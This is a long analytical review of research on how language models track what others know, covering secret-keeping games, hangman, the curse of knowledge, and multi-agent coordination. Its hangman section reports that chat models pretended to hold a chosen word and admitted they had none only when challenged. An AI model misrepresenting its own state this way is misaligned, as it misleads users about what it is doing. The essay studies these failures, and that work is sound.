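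Zhang's study is a preprint, and its scenes are short, follow templates and contain one hidden fact each. Long scenes with several characters might be harder, because there is more to keep track of, or easier, because the secret is less prominent. The proprietary models ran at the lowest reasoning setting their providers allow, and more reasoning cut Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak sharply, so some of these figures probably overstate what users would see. On the other hand, the companion asked these models only one kind of question, about the content of the speech. The scoring looks sound, since human annotators agreed with the automatic scorer on 773 of 782 replies.

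### When the story doesn't mention who knows what

Unlike ordinary stories, Zhang's scene records list what each character can perceive. *Are LLMs Smarter Than Chimpanzees? (2026)* tested people and models using summaries of 500 short stories. GPT-5 found or inserted a fact that one character couldn't know at a certain point, then wrote a question about what that character would do next, with one answer that fitted someone who didn't know the fact and one that fitted someone who did.

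Suppose a man is in love with a woman who thinks he is weird. He might confess if he doesn't know this and lose his nerve if he does. If the story also describes him as very shy, he might lose his nerve either way, so the question no longer tests whether a model uses what he knows. Human annotators rewrote questions like this one and removed any statement that the character was unaware of the fact. They changed about 40% of the material.

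Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 69% correct, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 67%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 66% and GPT-5.4 with 61%. Most open-weight models scored close to 50%, which is what guessing would give. People scored 92%, though this figure comes from only two annotators and 50 questions.

In a second task, the models had to spot stories in which a character acts on knowledge they couldn't have. Claude Opus 4.5 classified 68% of stories correctly, compared with 76% for people. Other models tended to give the same answer regardless of the story, which may not be apparent from an average near 50%. GPT-4o accepted 92% of the sound stories but caught only 10% of the faulty ones, while Gemini 3 Pro caught 86% of the faulty ones but accepted only 28% of the sound ones.

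Telling models to pay attention to what the character knew raised their scores for predicting actions by 14.8 percentage points on average, and the best model reached 85%. The researchers conclude that models don't understand how people's actions depend on their knowledge. But an instruction to pay attention can't teach a model this dependency, so the improvement suggests that many models could already use it but didn't until they were told it mattered. The gap between 85% and 92% is too small to mean much with so few human answers.

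### Do a model's beliefs about people fit its predictions?

A model that understands how beliefs lead to actions should be able to reason from either one to the other. If a man walks past a nearby box to open a basket across the room, the model should infer that he expects something better in the basket. If it is told that he expects this, it should predict that he will walk past the box to the basket.

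Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, tested this with a character who chooses between two closed containers, one beside him and the other about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. They recorded the probability GPT-4o gave to each choice under all 243 combinations of what was in the containers, what the character believed was in them and which fruit he liked. GPT-4o's predictions came closest to those of a formal model that weighs beliefs, desires and effort as people do.

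They then changed the setting to a film festival, where the character chooses between a film in five minutes and one in ninety. Every combination in the first setting had a counterpart in the second, but GPT-4o's predictions in the two settings were only moderately correlated (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match). Its inferences about what the character believed were more strongly correlated (0.78), while its inferences about what he wanted were barely correlated (0.18).

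I put less weight on the first of these numbers than Muchovej and colleagues do, because waiting an extra 85 minutes is a bigger inconvenience than walking fifty steps, and a sensible observer might predict different choices.

 

Muchovej and colleagues ran a stricter check within each setting. They gave GPT-4o the beliefs and desires it had inferred from a character's action and tested whether it would predict that same action. In both settings, it often didn't. GPT-4o could give sensible answers when inferring beliefs and desires from actions, and when predicting actions from beliefs and desires, without basing both on one consistent understanding of the character.

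This evidence comes from one model, a May 2024 version that Muchovej and colleagues tested that November. They expect other models to behave similarly but did not test any.

Yin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Belief Inference to Task Action*, compared beliefs and actions in much newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-6.1 Sol. In one task, five people share their calendars, and two of them later learn that one of their commitments can't move. Only some of the others hear about it. For each person, the model has to state what that person believes about everybody's calendar, and separately give the cheapest plan for five meetings that the person could propose based on those beliefs.

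Claude Opus 5.5 got every belief right in 455 cases, but it found the best available plan in only 309 of them (67.9%). Much of this shortfall comes from difficulty with scheduling. On a matched set of 335 cases, Claude found the best plan 232 times unaided and 283 times when Yin and colleagues gave it the correct beliefs in a symbolic format. It therefore still failed on 52 cases where it had nothing left to infer.

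High scores on this task don't prove much either, because a model that ignored everyone's perspective and planned perfectly from the true calendars would have been right in 466 of 485 cases. The missing information changed the best plan in only the other 19. Gemini got all 19 right, while Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol each got 10. Those 19 cases come from only six scheduling problems, so they can't support a ranking of the three models.

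The second task is simpler and better isolates the use of beliefs. Two people move objects around a house, and the model has to choose where one of them would go to fetch something, based on what that person believes. Gemini got 99.4% of the individual beliefs right when asked about them, yet chose the wrong place in 30 of 218 cases. When Yin and colleagues put the correct beliefs in the prompt, Gemini and four of the other five models chose correctly every time.

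### A missing model of the person, or a storyteller's habit?

One explanation for these failures is that language models have no working mental model of the other person. They may answer "no, Mary doesn't know" because they recognise the kind of question, without being able to connect her ignorance to what she does next. The other explanation is that they learn from stories whose writers and readers know more than the characters do, and may continue a text from that all-knowing point of view out of habit unless something prompts them not to. Zhang favours the second explanation, pointing out that fiction often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports things the characters miss.

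A habit of this kind would explain the result with the mouldy crisps. When a two-sentence story opens with mould, a reader expects the mould to matter, so reporting it makes a better next event than paying. The habit would also explain why a reminder helps so much, since a model that hadn't learned how knowledge affects behaviour couldn't use one.

Zhang tested whether the instruction to play a role causes the leak by asking models to write the character's line as the scene's author instead. A competent novelist sees the whole scene but still writes a line that fits what the character heard. The models leaked 76 pp for speech the character couldn't understand and 81 pp for unheard speech, only about 6 pp less than when playing the character. This shows that the role-play instruction isn't the cause. It doesn't settle whether models know what the character missed and fail to use it, because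 a model that couldn't represent the character's ignorance would leak just as much when writing as the author.

The format effects count against the idea that Gemma-4-31B stays in character by reasoning about what the character knows. If it did, the layout of the record shouldn't matter. It has more likely learned a useful habit of holding back in response to certain kinds of input.

*Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* distinguishes three possibilities: models lack the ability to reason about others' beliefs, they have it but lack the habit of using it without being asked, or they represent beliefs but those representations don't influence which action they choose. *Belief Without Behavior (2026)* tested 16 models that process images as well as text, and its results point towards the third. Telling the models how deeply to reason about a partner's beliefs didn't reliably change how they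 acted. However, most of them also failed to produce coherent nonverbal signals, so they may have been unable to act on what they had worked out.

Habit seems the better explanation for most of the models that state the character's limits correctly and then ignore them, but it doesn't explain every case. Even when shown their own correct answers, the 2024 models GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B misjudged most of the people in SimpleToM, and GPT-4o's inferences and predictions were inconsistent with each other when Muchovej and colleagues asked about each directly. Among the newest models, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 kept Zhang's characters ignorant in every format. A model could hardly do that without grasping what the characters knew, at least when the record states it.

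## Can a model hide a secret it has been given?

Zhang's role-playing models leaked facts that their characters had missed, but nobody had asked them to keep those facts secret. If the garage owner adds to his note that buyers must not learn about the £6,000, the model has both a fact and an order to hide it. Researchers have studied simpler versions of this problem, in which the secret is a single word.

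### A secret word in a short story

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave a model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at it, and asked it for a short story on any subject. They used 15 secret words, including objects such as "lighthouse", abstract ideas such as "patience" and plainer words such as "invoice".

A second model, usually another copy of the writer, then read the stories in two tests. In the matching test, it saw two stories written with different secret words and had to say which one went with a given word, so guessing would score 50%. In the naming test, it saw one story and had up to 20 attempts to name the secret word. Some models tend to pick whichever story they see first, so Holtzman and West showed every pair in both orders.

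They also tried a stronger instruction, telling the writer to avoid any theme, image or word that a reader could associate with the secret. The table gives the results for seven models.

| Writer | Matched, "don't reveal" (%) | Named, "don't reveal" (of 30) | Matched, "actively hide" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 8 | 26.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 14 | 25.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 13 | 47.5 |
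| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 8 | 26.0 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 1 | 30.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 0 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 1 | 8.8 |

None of the stories contained the secret word, but some hardly hid it. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening and polishes a great lens, and the reader got the word on its first guess. Sonnet, with "violin", described a stringed instrument in an abandoned shop. Opus's story for "cactus" was less obvious. It described a drive back to Arizona and a greenhouse full of succulents, and the reader needed nine guesses.

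Ordering the models to keep the word secret had a limited effect. When Holtzman and West stated the word without asking for secrecy, readers matched the stories of Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet almost perfectly. The order lowered the readers' scores for these models by 20 to 27 percentage points, but they stayed well above chance. Readers matched Opus's stories 78% of the time with or without the order.

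A copy of the model that wrote a story might recognise its own habits rather than the secret, so Holtzman and West also had Opus and DeepSeek read other models' stories. Opus matched DeepSeek's stories to their secrets 86.7% of the time, better than DeepSeek did itself. This suggests that a reader can find the clues in the text without being a copy of the writer.

Each model's matching score is less precise than it looks. It comes from 420 decisions, but these pair the same 15 stories in every possible way, so one unusually revealing story affects many of them. The leak is real, but words as distinctive as "violin" exaggerate it. With 15 common nouns drawn at random, such as "panel" and "minority", Opus's score fell to 62.6% and Sonnet's to 60.0%.

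Holtzman and West suggest that the leak follows from how these models work. A model must process the secret to avoid it, and a story requires many free choices, such as where it takes place and what the main character does for a living. When several options are about equally good, the most prominent thing in a short prompt can determine which one the model picks. They illustrate the risk with a financial assistant that has been told not to mention that its company is short of capital and then writes about "running out of money" in an unrelated report. If they are right, a longer prompt might dilute the effect. The garage's model has an advertisement, a whole conversation and the secret in its context, but Holtzman and West didn't test a prompt like that.

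### Hiding the word harder

With the stronger instruction, the readers named the secret in 2 of 210 trials, down from 45. If the aim is to stop someone from naming the word, the instruction clearly succeeded.

In the matching test, however, accuracy fell far below 50% for six of the seven models. Opus, hiding "patience", wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the kitchen wall and then drives at over ninety, so a reader asked which of two stories goes with "patience" will pick the other one. The models had switched from writing towards the secret to writing away from it, which also gives information about it. If a reader is wrong 75% of the time, anyone who knows to reverse the answers will be right 75% of the time. For GPT-5.4, reversing them would give 91% accuracy. Only DeepSeek came close to neutral.

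To use this, an observer needs a candidate word and has to know that the writer was avoiding its secret. Otherwise, a story about a furious man could as easily mean that the secret is "anger". Holtzman and West told the readers to look for topics that the writer seemed to be avoiding. This raised accuracy to 59.5% for Opus and 69.8% for Grok 4, but the other four models they tried it on stayed below 50%, so most readers couldn't use the information even with a hint.

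An observer can guess the secret more easily from several texts than from one. With the stronger instruction, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse whatever the secret was, unless it was "lighthouse". Then it wrote about a hospital waiting room instead.

### Jokes, essays and GPT-5.4

Short jokes leaked nothing, with every model's score between 46% and 55%. Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words, and for the other four it told a joke about a library that it also told when it had no secret. A stock joke leaves no choices for the secret to influence, so this result doesn't show skill at hiding. Jokes with several paragraphs of setup leaked about as much as stories for Sonnet (71.9%) and DeepSeek (70.0%), and less than stories for the other models.

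Holtzman and West also asked five of the models for a five-paragraph essay on a topic of their choice. Llama leaked its word through its choice of topic, for example by writing about live music when the word was "violin", and scored 71.4%. The other four scored between 45% and 53%. The essays were nearly as long as the stories, so length can't explain the difference between the two. Holtzman and West think the rigid format leaves less room for the secret, although the models may tend to return to the same essay topics, as Opus does with jokes.

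GPT-5.4 scored below chance even with the milder instruction. It also did so with the random nouns (41.0%) and with words it had chosen itself (32.6%), so the result is probably not a fluke. The results varied widely by word. The reader always matched "entropy" correctly and never matched "bracket". The score rose to 55.5% when the secret was in the user's message instead of the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). With no request for secrecy, it was 99%.

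One possible explanation is that GPT-5.4 treats an order not to hint at the secret as an order to steer away from it, whereas most of the other models steer away only when told to. But other models could detect little in its stories, since Opus matched them correctly 43.3% of the time and DeepSeek exactly 50%.

### Hinting to one listener but not another

A writer can always protect a secret by writing about something else, unless the message has to tell one person something while keeping it from another. A teacher has this problem when giving a stuck pupil a hint without giving the rest of the class the answer. *SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) turns a party game called The Chameleon into a test of this ability.

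The model sees a category, a list of 10 to 12 words that belong to it, and which word is the secret. It writes a message of up to five words. An ally who knows the secret then has to pick out this message from among five decoys written without knowledge of the secret. An outsider, the chameleon, sees the category, the list and the message, and has to guess the secret. Other language models play the ally and the chameleon, and Avsian and Heck record the probability that each gives to the right answer.

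They rescale both probabilities so that guessing counts as 0 and certainty as 1. With six messages and a list of n words, this gives:

utility = (p_ally − 1/6) / (1 − 1/6)

leakage = (p_outsider − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

score = utility × (1 − leakage)

Anything worse than guessing counts as 0. If the ally gives the right message a probability of 0.90 and the outsider gives the right word out of 12 a probability of 0.45, the utility is 0.88, the leakage is 0.40 and the score is 0.88 × 0.60, or about 0.53. Because the score is a product, a message gets almost nothing if the ally can't decode it or the outsider can. "Fetch" for "dog" scored 0.1 out of 100 because it revealed everything to the outsider as well as the ally. "Rabbit" for "hat" is better, because somebody who already has a hat in mind thinks of the conjuring trick, while somebody reading down the list has no obvious reason to connect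 the two.

| Source of the message | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 95.2 | 67.1 | 29.5 |
| A synonym of the category | 31.5 | 7.6 | 28.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 98.5 | 75.4 | 23.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.3 | 11.9 | 9.5 |

Avsian and Heck score each message before averaging, so the last column is not the product of the averages beside it. Gemma's 34.9 is the best result among the nine models with plain prompting. Seven of the nine did worse than a simple rule that ignores the secret and sends another word for the category. Most models made their hints too easy for the outsider, while Gemini's hints helped neither listener.

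The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks, because Avsian and Heck counted only the best of three human answers to each problem, while each model gave one answer per problem. People were tested on 117 problems and the models on 1,394.

The instructions also differed. People were told to make the secret hard to guess for someone who didn't know it, and to avoid naming its most distinctive feature if that would give it away. The models were told to "strongly hint at the secret word" and to think about what sets it apart from the other candidates. Their instructions named the game but never mentioned the outsider's guess. A model that answered "fetch" was doing what the prompt asked, so much of the leakage may come from following instructions rather than from misjudging the outsider. To separate the two, someone would have to give the models the instructions that people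 received.

Avsian and Heck checked whether their artificial listeners behave like human ones. People playing the outsider guessed right 44.6% of the time, and the artificial outsider's first choice matched the most popular human guess on two thirds of the messages. The leakage figures therefore only roughly indicate what a person would infer.

### Giving the word away in an argument

In the full game, several players know the word, each gives a clue, and then they discuss who the Chameleon is. *SOCIALGYM* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models on it as part of a tournament of 22 games. Five of the models sometimes gave the secret word itself as their clue. Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest, did so in every game, and in one of them all four of its players gave the secret word, "sleet", as their clue.

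The two strongest models in the tournament, GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o, never did this, but they named the word in the discussion in 70% and 96% of their games, respectively. In one game, players running on GPT-5-mini gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout", and then one of them explained that these all pointed to rugby. The Chameleon takes part in the discussion and can still guess the word after the others have caught it. It guessed right in 63% of games when someone had named the word, compared with 15% when nobody had.

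The players were trying to justify their suspicions, and the natural way to show that a clue is good is to state what it refers to. A careful player would say only that one clue was much vaguer than the others. He and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt didn't warn players that the Chameleon could read their messages. But the rules listed the Chameleon as a participant, and its own messages appeared in the transcript, so a model that kept track of who was present could have inferred this.

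This looks like the weakness that FANToM measures. Across the ten models, the share of games in which a model kept the word out of its clues correlated more strongly with its FANToM score (0.85) than with its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning (0.34 to 0.51). These numbers are rough because there were only ten models, many of them small. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and GPT-5-mini from 2025, so newer models might manage the discussion better.

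### A secret that the model has to choose

In all these games, somebody gives the model its secret, and the secret stays in the context. In hangman, the host instead has to choose a word and stick to it while the player guesses letters. A reasoning model can choose a word in its hidden reasoning, but chat products commonly discard that reasoning after each reply. On the next turn, the model sees only the public conversation, which doesn't include the word.

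Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* that a model cannot host the game properly if it has only the conversation to work from. Suppose the host has shown five blanks and the player asks whether there is an A. The host must say no if the word is "house" and yes if it is "table". But the model reads the same conversation in both cases, so it is equally likely to say yes in each and can't be reliably right in both.

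Baldelli and colleagues present this as a proof that a model with access only to the public conversation cannot both keep the word secret and answer consistently with it. That claim is slightly too strong, because the proof applies only to hosts whose word varies from game to game. A model that chose "planet" in every game could answer each guess correctly, and a new player still wouldn't know the word.

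They then had four open-weight models host 50 games each. After four turns, they copied the conversation into separate branches. In one, they asked the model to reveal its word. In the others, they asked whether its word was the one it had revealed, or one of four alternatives that fit the same clues. A model passed if it said yes to its own word and no to the rest. Models with only the public conversation passed 2% to 12% of games. With a private notepad that they rewrote every turn, they passed 76% to 100%. Keeping all of the hidden reasoning worked about as well.

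The notepad didn't always help much. In a second game, the model plays a patient whose illness a medical student has to diagnose. Qwen3-32B improved only from 12% to 18% with the notepad, and it often named the illness during the conversation.

In November 2025, Baldelli and colleagues tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with hangman. All three acted as though they had a word in mind, and only admitted they didn't when challenged. In its reasoning summary, Gemini chose "galaxy" on the first turn. When the player guessed A, Gemini said the word had no A, and its reasoning now used the word "jungle". The model had no secret word to leak, though the player believed it did.

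*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often the choice changes. The researchers had models pick one of ten items and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After every answer, they asked the model, in a copy of the conversation, which item it had picked. GPT-4o changed its choice on 22.6% of turns and at least once in every game, even though they had set it to give its most likely answer each time. A model with a fixed habit, like always picking "planet", would not have changed its choice, so the choice must depend on the questions asked since. The player may never notice, because a model can switch from a polar bear to a panda without contradicting itself if its answers so far are true of both.

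In a simpler test, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025, *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*) asked 17 models to think of a number from 1 to 10, and then asked, in separate conversations, whether it was 1, whether it was 2, and so on. If a model has picked a number and answers honestly, its probabilities of answering yes must add up to 1. For 11 of the models, the total was less than 0.05, because they said no to almost everything. One version of GPT-4o had a total of 1.085, which is close to 1, but its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell almost to zero when it was 1 to 40.

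In a longer game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions about an object it had supposedly chosen, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. They attribute this to the missing memory, but the figure rose to only 27.5% when they told it the object at every step and gave it the correct rankings by size and weight. Most of those failures must be ordinary mistakes in comparing things.

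### Influence, misjudgment and disclosure

The garage's model doesn't have the hangman problem with the £6,000, because the owner's note stays in its context. It could still give the figure away in any of the ways the other three studies measure, and doing well in one of those studies is weak evidence that it would do well in the others.

In the story study, the writer has nothing to communicate about its secret, but the secret still influences the wording. Knowing what the reader knows isn't enough to prevent this. Opus could name the secret word from its own story in nearly half of the trials, so it could recognise leaks that it hadn't avoided while writing. To avoid them, it would have had to reread its draft as someone who didn't know the word.

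In SNEAK, models hint at the secret on purpose, and the hard part is judging how each listener will interpret the hint. Most of their hints were too clear. The curse of knowledge should instead make hints too vague, because a speaker who knows the secret tends to think everyone will see what the hint refers to. The clear hints fit a model that follows its instructions, or forgets about the outsider, better than one that overestimates what the outsider knows.

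In the SocialGym discussions, the models state the secret word outright. A program that searched for the word would have found it in the messages but not in the stories.

These mistakes would help Priya to different degrees. Plain disclosure gives her the figure at once. If the model answers an offer of £5,900 by saying she is very close, she can roughly infer the figure, and a model that misjudges how much she can infer might write this without meaning to help her. The figure's influence on the model's wording would probably help her least, because a reply about a van leaves far fewer free choices than a story does, and she has no second reply, written for a different lowest price, to compare it with.

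## Do models assume that the people they help know too much?

Even with no secret to protect, a model that is trying to help someone may leave out information they need because of the curse of knowledge, the tendency to assume that others know what you know. Suppose Priya comes to see the van, and the garage's model tells her it is "third on the left", based on a plan of the yard that she doesn't have. The directions are correct on the plan, but they won't help her if she came in by the back gate.

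### A guide and a follower

Baek, Liu and Ukpong (2025), in *Emergence*, built a similar situation in a simulated house. One agent, the guide, sees the whole room. Its partner, the follower, sees only objects within two metres and roughly in front of it. The guide gives instructions in words, and the follower either moves or asks a question. The pair succeeds if the follower gets within a metre of a target, such as an apple, in 30 steps or fewer.

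In 100 tasks, the guide found the target 35 times and the follower reached it 17 times. Baek and colleagues attribute this gap to the curse of knowledge. In one failed run, the guide said that the apple was directly to the follower's left and told it to move left. The direction was correct from the guide's starting position, but the follower was facing another way and walked into a wall. In another, the follower hit a cabinet, and the guide told it to move left again.

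The follower could correct this kind of mistake by asking a question. In one successful run, the guide saw the apple on the dining table and told the follower to move forward three steps. The follower could see only a wall and a sofa, so it asked which direction the table was from the sofa. The guide then told it to turn right and explained that the table was behind the sofa. Followers asked an average of 2.00 questions per successful run and 0.99 per failed run. Guides gave about 25 instructions in both cases.

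Baek and colleagues conclude that questions cause success, but their figures show only a correlation. They describe instruction alone and instruction with questions as two methods, but don't give a separate success rate for each. The correlation could have another cause. For example, a follower standing near a sofa may find it easier both to ask a good question and to reach the apple.

Some of the gap probably has causes other than misjudged knowledge. An agent with full sight, working alone, reached the target in only 16 tasks, and a short-sighted one in 11. The guided follower therefore did about as well as an agent that could see everything, and much of the difficulty lay in getting around the room. Baek and colleagues also describe the 35% sometimes as how often the guide saw the target and sometimes as how often it reached it. If the figure is how often the guide saw the target, some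 gap would remain even with perfect instructions.

The guide's mistakes are more striking because a single model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both parts and, according to Baek and colleagues, had both views in its context. When it wrote "move left", it had the follower's view available but didn't use it, much like the models that recognised that Mary was unaware of the mouldy crisps and still misjudged her.

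### Choosing the word a partner would choose

Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested the same skill with a word game. Two copies of a model each get a profession and see the same four words. They win if they choose the same word without communicating. In one game, a tailor and a surgeon choose from "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The best choice depends on who knows whose profession, and the prompt tells both players who knows what.

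| Who knows what | Expected word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric: each knows the other's profession | stitches | It suits both professions |
| Asymmetric: the tailor knows about the surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know about the tailor | scalpel | The surgeon has no reason to choose a tailor's word, so the tailor must choose the surgeon's |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | It is the only word unconnected to either profession |

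In the asymmetric game, the surgeon only has to pick the word closest to its own job, so the tailor does most of the perspective-taking.

Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models on ten pairs of professions. For most models, both players chose the expected word in only about 20–30% of asymmetric games, which is unreliable but well above the 6% expected from random choices. In most failures, the informed player chose its own word ("fabric") or the shared one ("stitches"). One model playing the tailor credited its partner with knowledge from its own context, reasoning that "the surgeon knows I'm a tailor" although the prompt had explicitly denied this, and chose "fabric". In many other failed games, though, the model's reasoning described both players' knowledge correctly and it still chose the wrong word.

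Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, matching almost every time in the symmetric and asymmetric games. It struggled when neither player knew the other's profession, unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the other models almost always failed these games without that prompt and matched in 10–30% of them with it.

Gemini's result is a little hard to interpret because Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the word lists. The expected words may have been obvious to it because it had chosen them to suit a tailor or a surgeon. Each model also played against a copy of itself, which should make agreement easier than it would be with a person. Rocca and colleagues tested no human players for comparison, and two of their ten scenarios are nearly identical games between a tailor and a surgeon. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the only frontier model they tested, so the low scores are little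 evidence about the strongest models from other companies.

### Knowing the answer without knowing why it is hard

The tailor's extra knowledge is one line in its prompt, whereas a model acting as a tutor has extra knowledge that it learned in training and that is stored in its weights. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked 21 models to rate how difficult exam questions are for students. The 4,183 questions came from the US medical licensing exam, a Cambridge English reading test and the two parts of the SAT, a US college admission test, and all had difficulty levels based on real students' results.

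The study measured how closely each model's ranking of the questions by difficulty matched the students' results, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.28, ranging from 0.13 for the medical questions to 0.41 for SAT maths. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44. GPT-5 answered about 95% of the questions correctly but scored only 0.34 for judging their difficulty. The more advanced models also tended to rate questions as easier than students found them.

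Part of the reason may be that the questions students find hardest are often easy for models. More than 90% of the models solved 70.4% of the hardest third of the medical questions. If a model answers all of these correctly, its own results don't indicate which ones students fail.

Li and colleagues also told the models to answer as a weak student would. This usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. For example, GPT-5's accuracy on the medical questions fell from 94.6% to 93.9%.

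The curse of knowledge isn't the only possible explanation. Li and colleagues showed the models the correct answer when they rated a question, much as Camerer and colleagues showed students the 1980 earnings. Without ratings from models that hadn't seen the answer, we can't separate the effect of seeing it from that of what the models learned in training. Knowing less didn't help by itself either, since Llama 2 7B, one of the weakest models at answering the questions, had an average score of 0.04.

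Medical exam questions may also show few signs of how difficult they are. Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026), in *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, point out that exam writers remove padding, misleading details and accidental clues. The best system in a 2024 competition on the same medical questions scored 0.25.

Xiong and colleagues had more success with newer models. Claude Opus 5, asked to rate each question directly, scored 0.443 on 201 of the medical licensing questions and 0.488 on 158 from an exam for physician assistants. They also asked other models which of two questions examinees would find harder, and combined thousands of answers into a ranking. For Gemma 4 31B, this raised the score on the licensing questions from 0.349 to 0.424. Xiong and colleagues suggest that rating a single question requires knowing how able the examinees are, while comparing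 two questions depends less on this. If so, some of the apparent curse of knowledge comes from missing information about the examinees.

Role-playing can also work better than Li and colleagues found. In *Take Out Your Calculators*, Acquaye, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models act as whole classrooms of pupils at four levels of ability and answer 631 maths questions from a US national assessment. The correlation between the shares of simulated and real pupils who got each question right was up to 0.75 for 9- to 10-year-olds and 0.82 for pupils in their last year of school. When the models were asked directly what percentage of pupils would succeed, their predictions were poor.

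Acquaye and colleagues gave the models descriptions of what pupils at each level can do, while Li and colleagues deliberately said little about what a weak student is like. The choice of model also mattered, as the Gemma models gave better predictions than the larger Llama and Qwen models, which are better at maths. Acquaye and colleagues think that models which are very good at maths struggle to make realistic mistakes.

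But weakness at maths can't be the whole explanation. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-27B solved similar shares of the questions (81% and 83%), but their correlations with real results for 13- to 14-year-olds were 0.44 and 0.72. Some models seem to be better than others at acting as a pupil who knows less than they do.

### What a sender leaves out

When several agents each hold part of the information, their messages can fail for reasons other than misjudging each other. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, distinguish three such reasons: the message format may be unable to carry what matters, the sender may not select the right fact, or the recipient may misuse a fact it received.

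The first can happen even when both agents are accurate. Suppose one knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and the other knows which was delivered. If the two types are equally likely, each agent correctly reports a 50% chance that they match. Together, these reports don't help determine whether the connectors match, but naming the connectors would settle it. In a fuller version with several product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while passing on the specifications gave it in all 60.

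To test selection, Chu and Shen gave one agent an error code and another a manual listing a yes-or-no decision for each code. When the agent with the manual had to write a short message without knowing the code, two Qwen models got 74 of 100 cases right. When the other agent sent the code first, they got all 100.

Gemma-4-E4B, a small model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges and got 35 answers right. This is about what we would expect if it had answered correctly in the 18 exchanges that included the code and guessed in the other 32. Leaving out the one thing the partner can't see looks like assuming the partner already knows it, but it might only mean that a small model didn't follow the procedure.

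The third failure appeared with a manual of 1,024 entries. One of the Qwen models received the complete manual in compressed form and still got three of 25 cases wrong. It got all 25 right when Chu and Shen gave it more room to reason, so the errors did not come from a sender misjudging what it needed.

VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *Flout at Your Own Risk*, define what a good instruction requires. In their game, three guides each see one side of a block structure and tell a builder what to place, rather like the director task with three directors. An instruction has to be true of what the guide sees and add something that isn't already on the board. They measure how completely the builder could recover the guide's information as:

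recoverability = (facts that the guide both states and sees) / (facts that the guide states or still needs to state)

If a guide sees two missing blocks and mentions one, recoverability is 1/2. If its description of that block could also refer to a block that isn't there, recoverability falls to 1/3. A guide can therefore fail its partner by omitting something or by being vague.

Their tests also suggest caution about blaming unequal knowledge for poor teamwork. A lone builder that saw all three sides and chose from a list of three legal moves at each step completed 92–93% of the structure. When three guides had to instruct the builder, the team completed only 40–46%, even though everyone could still see all three sides and so had no private information to misjudge. Part of the drop may come from losing the list of moves, and the rest from having to work through messages.

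### Misjudged knowledge or poor checking?

In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) examined 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents solving four kinds of puzzle. The pairs succeeded 60.5% of the time. They did best, at 80%, on a puzzle where each agent sees a picture with different objects missing and the pair must find all the differences. They did worst, at 34%, when one agent had to describe a sequence of abstract shapes for the other to reproduce. On a third puzzle, both agents saw the same grid, but they failed 27% of the time.

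This pattern doesn't fit the idea that the main problem is misjudging what a partner knows. Abstract shapes are hard to describe and recognise in themselves, and the agents with the shared grid could only have misjudged each other's tools or plans. Hernandez and Wilson found that unsuccessful pairs often ignored feedback and repeated a strategy that had already failed. They think these agents were too ready to go along with each other, whereas people tend to be too attached to their own perspective. Adding instructions aimed at the observed failures raised success to 70.5% in 200 further conversations. GPT-4o also did the initial search for errors in these conversations, so it may have missed mistakes that it tends to make.

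Both kinds of fault appear in the simulated house. The guide that says "left" from its own viewpoint has misjudged what its partner can see. The follower that walks into a wall it can see has failed to check the instruction, and the guide that then repeats the instruction has ignored the result. The collision would not have happened if the guide had given a correct instruction or the follower had questioned the bad one.

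A person would probably stop before the wall, but might not tell the model that its directions were wrong, so the garage's model should ask Priya which gate she came in by before directing her to the van.

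## How does a model store what someone else believes?

Suppose a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." It should answer blue when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is, and red when asked what colour the cup is. A model that gets both right must keep the two colours apart. Its answers don't show how it does this, but researchers can examine the calculations inside an open-weight model.

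A model turns each word into a long list of numbers, called activations, and recalculates that list in a series of layers. The activations depend on the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay fixed after training. Within each layer, components called attention heads copy information from earlier words to later ones, so a colour mentioned at the start can reach the end of the text, where the model produces its answer.

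### Reading a belief from the activations

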